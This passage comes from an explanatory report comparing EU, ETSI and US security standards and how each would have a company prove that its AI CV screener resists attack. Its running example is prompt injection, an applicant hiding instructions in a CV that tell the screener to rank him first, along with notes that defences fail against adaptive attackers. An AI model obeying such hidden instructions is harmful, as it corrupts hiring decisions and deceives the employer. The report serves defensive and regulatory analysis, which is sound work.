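4. A provider who follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities assume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless evidence shows otherwise.
5. The provider collects its risk analysis, design records and test reports in technical documentation, carries out a conformity assessment and signs a declaration.

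In the last step, providers assess their own systems for most uses in Annex III, including recruitment. The amendment's new list of specialities for outside assessors (notified bodies) includes only biometric and emotion-recognition systems from Annex III. So nobody outside the company has to examine the system before Ben starts screening applicants, though an authority can ask for the documentation later.

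Only one harmonised standard for the Act exists so far, EN 18286, which covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. It gives none for Article 15, so a certificate would show that the company has an orderly process for testing its screener, but not how the screener behaves under attack.

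### The draft European standard on cybersecurity

The draft standard meant to support Article 15's security duties is prEN 18282. It went out for enquiry in May 2026, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, gives 15 July as the end of the German comment period. *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, cites a European Parliament research note as saying that every harmonised standard was still under development except the one on quality management, published in October. The standards committee had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

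CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a sequence of tasks in which the provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter, chooses measures, tests them and documents the result. For each of the five items in Article 15, the draft has separate requirements on preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling. The testing chapter covers red-team tests, acceptance criteria, what testers should assume about the attacker's knowledge, and the events that should trigger a new test.

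The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but it defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which does not describe a CV with an added paragraph of instructions. The clause on threats to generative models is about a page long, while data poisoning takes up roughly two pages. The committee leaves conventional security to other standards and allows providers to use another measure when a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided they justify this in the documentation.

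High-risk systems may have a second way to comply. The amendment repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components. If a high-risk system meets that law's essential requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration covers them, authorities also treat it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first standard for that law in November 2026. Whether this route would include testing for injection depends on how thoroughly manufacturers cover AI-specific attacks in their risk assessments.

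### ETSI EN 304 223

The European standards body ETSI has already published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard with 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of old models and data. It applies to AI systems of any risk level except those built only for research, so it would cover both the company's email assistant and its CV screener.

It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers must test every released system as part of a security assessment, and the operator must test it again before use. Developers must also give the system only the permissions it needs. If they cannot fix a threat, they must tell the operator, who must tell the users. Hiring independent testers and repeating the security tests after a major update are only recommended.

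EN 304 223 does not seem to be a harmonised standard. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU law as its basis. A company that follows the standard can show good practice to customers, but gets no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

### The American route

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* sets out what organisations should consider but leaves them to choose the measures. Another NIST publication, SP 800-53, catalogues specific controls for all kinds of computer systems, such as limiting permissions or logging events. Its use is mandatory for federal agencies and optional for private companies.

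NIST is developing sets of AI controls, called overlays, from this catalogue. Besides those for assistants and single agents, it plans overlays for predictive models, for several agents working together, and for AI developers. Kressel and colleagues offer a framework to use until NIST finishes the overlays. It links each AI threat to existing controls, describes the remaining risk, and gives assessors questions to ask the system's owners. It follows the usual assessment process so that assessors don't have to learn a new one.

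The US Department of Defense (DoD) has gone further in its own systems. DoD's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) matches attacks at each stage of an AI system's life to recommended controls. Teams choose the controls that are appropriate and feasible, record deviations in a security plan and track unresolved risks until they close them. The guide's advice is flexible, but the procedure around it is binding. An authorising official must approve every system on the basis of an assessment, including systems that contractors run for the department. The official can therefore refuse a system before anyone uses it, a power that Article 15 gives nobody over Ben's CV screener.

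Some state laws also touch on security. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and use outside assessors, but it does not require an audit. Rules under California's privacy law will require yearly cybersecurity audits of many large businesses that handle a lot of personal data, with the first certifications due in 2028. Those audits could cover an AI developer's access controls and encryption, but they are not designed to measure how a model reacts to hostile text. New York City already requires independent audits of automated hiring tools for bias, but not for security.

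### Proof that a CV cannot steer the assistant

Suppose a job applicant hides a paragraph in his CV that tells the company's AI screener to rank him first, and the company claims that the screener resists such instructions. Different evidence would count for this claim under each set of rules.

| Rules | Evidence the company would need | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 without a harmonised standard | Its own argument that the measures are appropriate, with risk analysis and test reports | The company, and later perhaps a national authority |
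| Article 15 with prEN 18282, if the Commission lists it | Injection among the identified threats, chosen measures, adversarial tests with stated assumptions about the attacker, and results that meet acceptance criteria | The same, but with a common yardstick |
| ETSI's standard | A threat analysis, minimal permissions, tests before release and before use, and logs | Customers, or an assessor who uses ETSI's companion guide to conformance |
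| NIST's controls | Records, staff interviews and tests showing that the selected controls work | An agency's assessor and authorising official, or a private company's own management |

If the company added hidden instructions from a public collection to 300 CVs and none changed the ranking, it would largely satisfy ETSI's duty to test, since the standard sets no minimum number of attempts and no maximum success rate. If the 300 were a fair sample of future attacks, the true success rate would probably be below 1%. But they are old attacks, and published defences that scored almost perfectly on old attacks failed against attackers who adapted. Under prEN 18282 the company would at least have to consider what the attacker knows, and an assessor could ask why the testers never changed the text after an attack failed.

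Permissions are easier to prove. An assessor who follows NIST's method can read the list of the screener's tools, ask an administrator who may change it, and then try to make the screener send a message. NIST's catalogue has a control called "reference monitor" with the same three conditions that Anderson set out in 1972, though none of NIST's standard selections of controls includes it. These checks can give strong evidence of protection against a stranger who wants to steal data. They do not help against the applicant, because the screener is allowed to rank candidates, so the company could have excellent evidence of least privilege and still hire the wrong person.

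The best evidence would show that the software removes text a human reader can't see, that a person reviews a random sample of rejected CVs, and that testers who knew about both measures had a fixed number of attempts to get past them. All of the rules allow this evidence, but only the draft European standard clearly encourages the company to produce it.

### Higher minimum or more paperwork

The argument for such rules starts from how little many developers do to protect their systems. Few of the public tool-server projects that Zhang and colleagues scanned showed signs of even basic limits on spending or calls, and LiteLLM left an exposed master key valid for months. Requirements to restrict permissions, keep logs, plan for recovery and test before release would remove many easy opportunities for attack, though they would not stop a skilled attacker. They also help buyers. A small company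 cannot make a large provider explain its tests, but it can write ETSI's standard into a contract, which then requires the provider to disclose to the company any threats the provider could not fix.

The argument against these duties is that a company can produce all the required documents and remain easy to attack. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* provides a checklist for the article that includes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A provider with a weak test and a full report can answer yes. Self-assessment makes the problem worse, because the person who decides whether the test was good enough may also be responsible for the launch date.

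Standards also become outdated. The AI Act's five items reflect research from before 2024, when attacks on classifiers were the best-understood problem. To save time, the standards organisations decided in October 2025 that a draft approved at the enquiry stage can skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. If an expert pointed out in June 2026 that an injection test was obsolete, the first edition could still include it.

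The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 for more transparency in how these organisations write the AI standards. This matters in practice to outsiders because the German edition of the draft costs at least €149.80, while ETSI's standard is free to download.

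A precise rule is easier to check and enforce than a vague one, but it goes out of date sooner. The draft favours flexibility and acknowledges that nobody can eliminate every risk. Standards would remove part of this conflict if they fixed the testing method and left the list of attacks open. For example, a standard could require testers who know the defence, a minimum number of attempts per goal, a published success rate and a new test whenever the underlying model changes. An assessor can check each of these without knowing which attacks will be common in 2028. Requirements on permissions and logs also age slowly, because they do not depend on the attack.

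### Enforcement so far

Article 15 does not apply until December 2027, but authorities are preparing to enforce it. Legal 500 reports that Germany has put its Federal Network Agency in charge of coordinating supervision, with the financial regulator BaFin responsible for certain systems at banks and insurers. The AI Office will supervise systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model, with some exceptions. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines, and it must publish its decisions with the names of the parties and any penalties. The national authority would normally supervise the company's screener, because it is built on someone else's model.

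The maximum fine for breaching the duties on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller companies. The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to prohibited uses of AI.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of the largest models since August 2026, but no fine for a breach of Article 55 appears to have become public by early December. The American framework has no penalties of its own for private companies. The strictest sanction in any of these schemes is still the Defense Department's ban on operating a system without authorisation.
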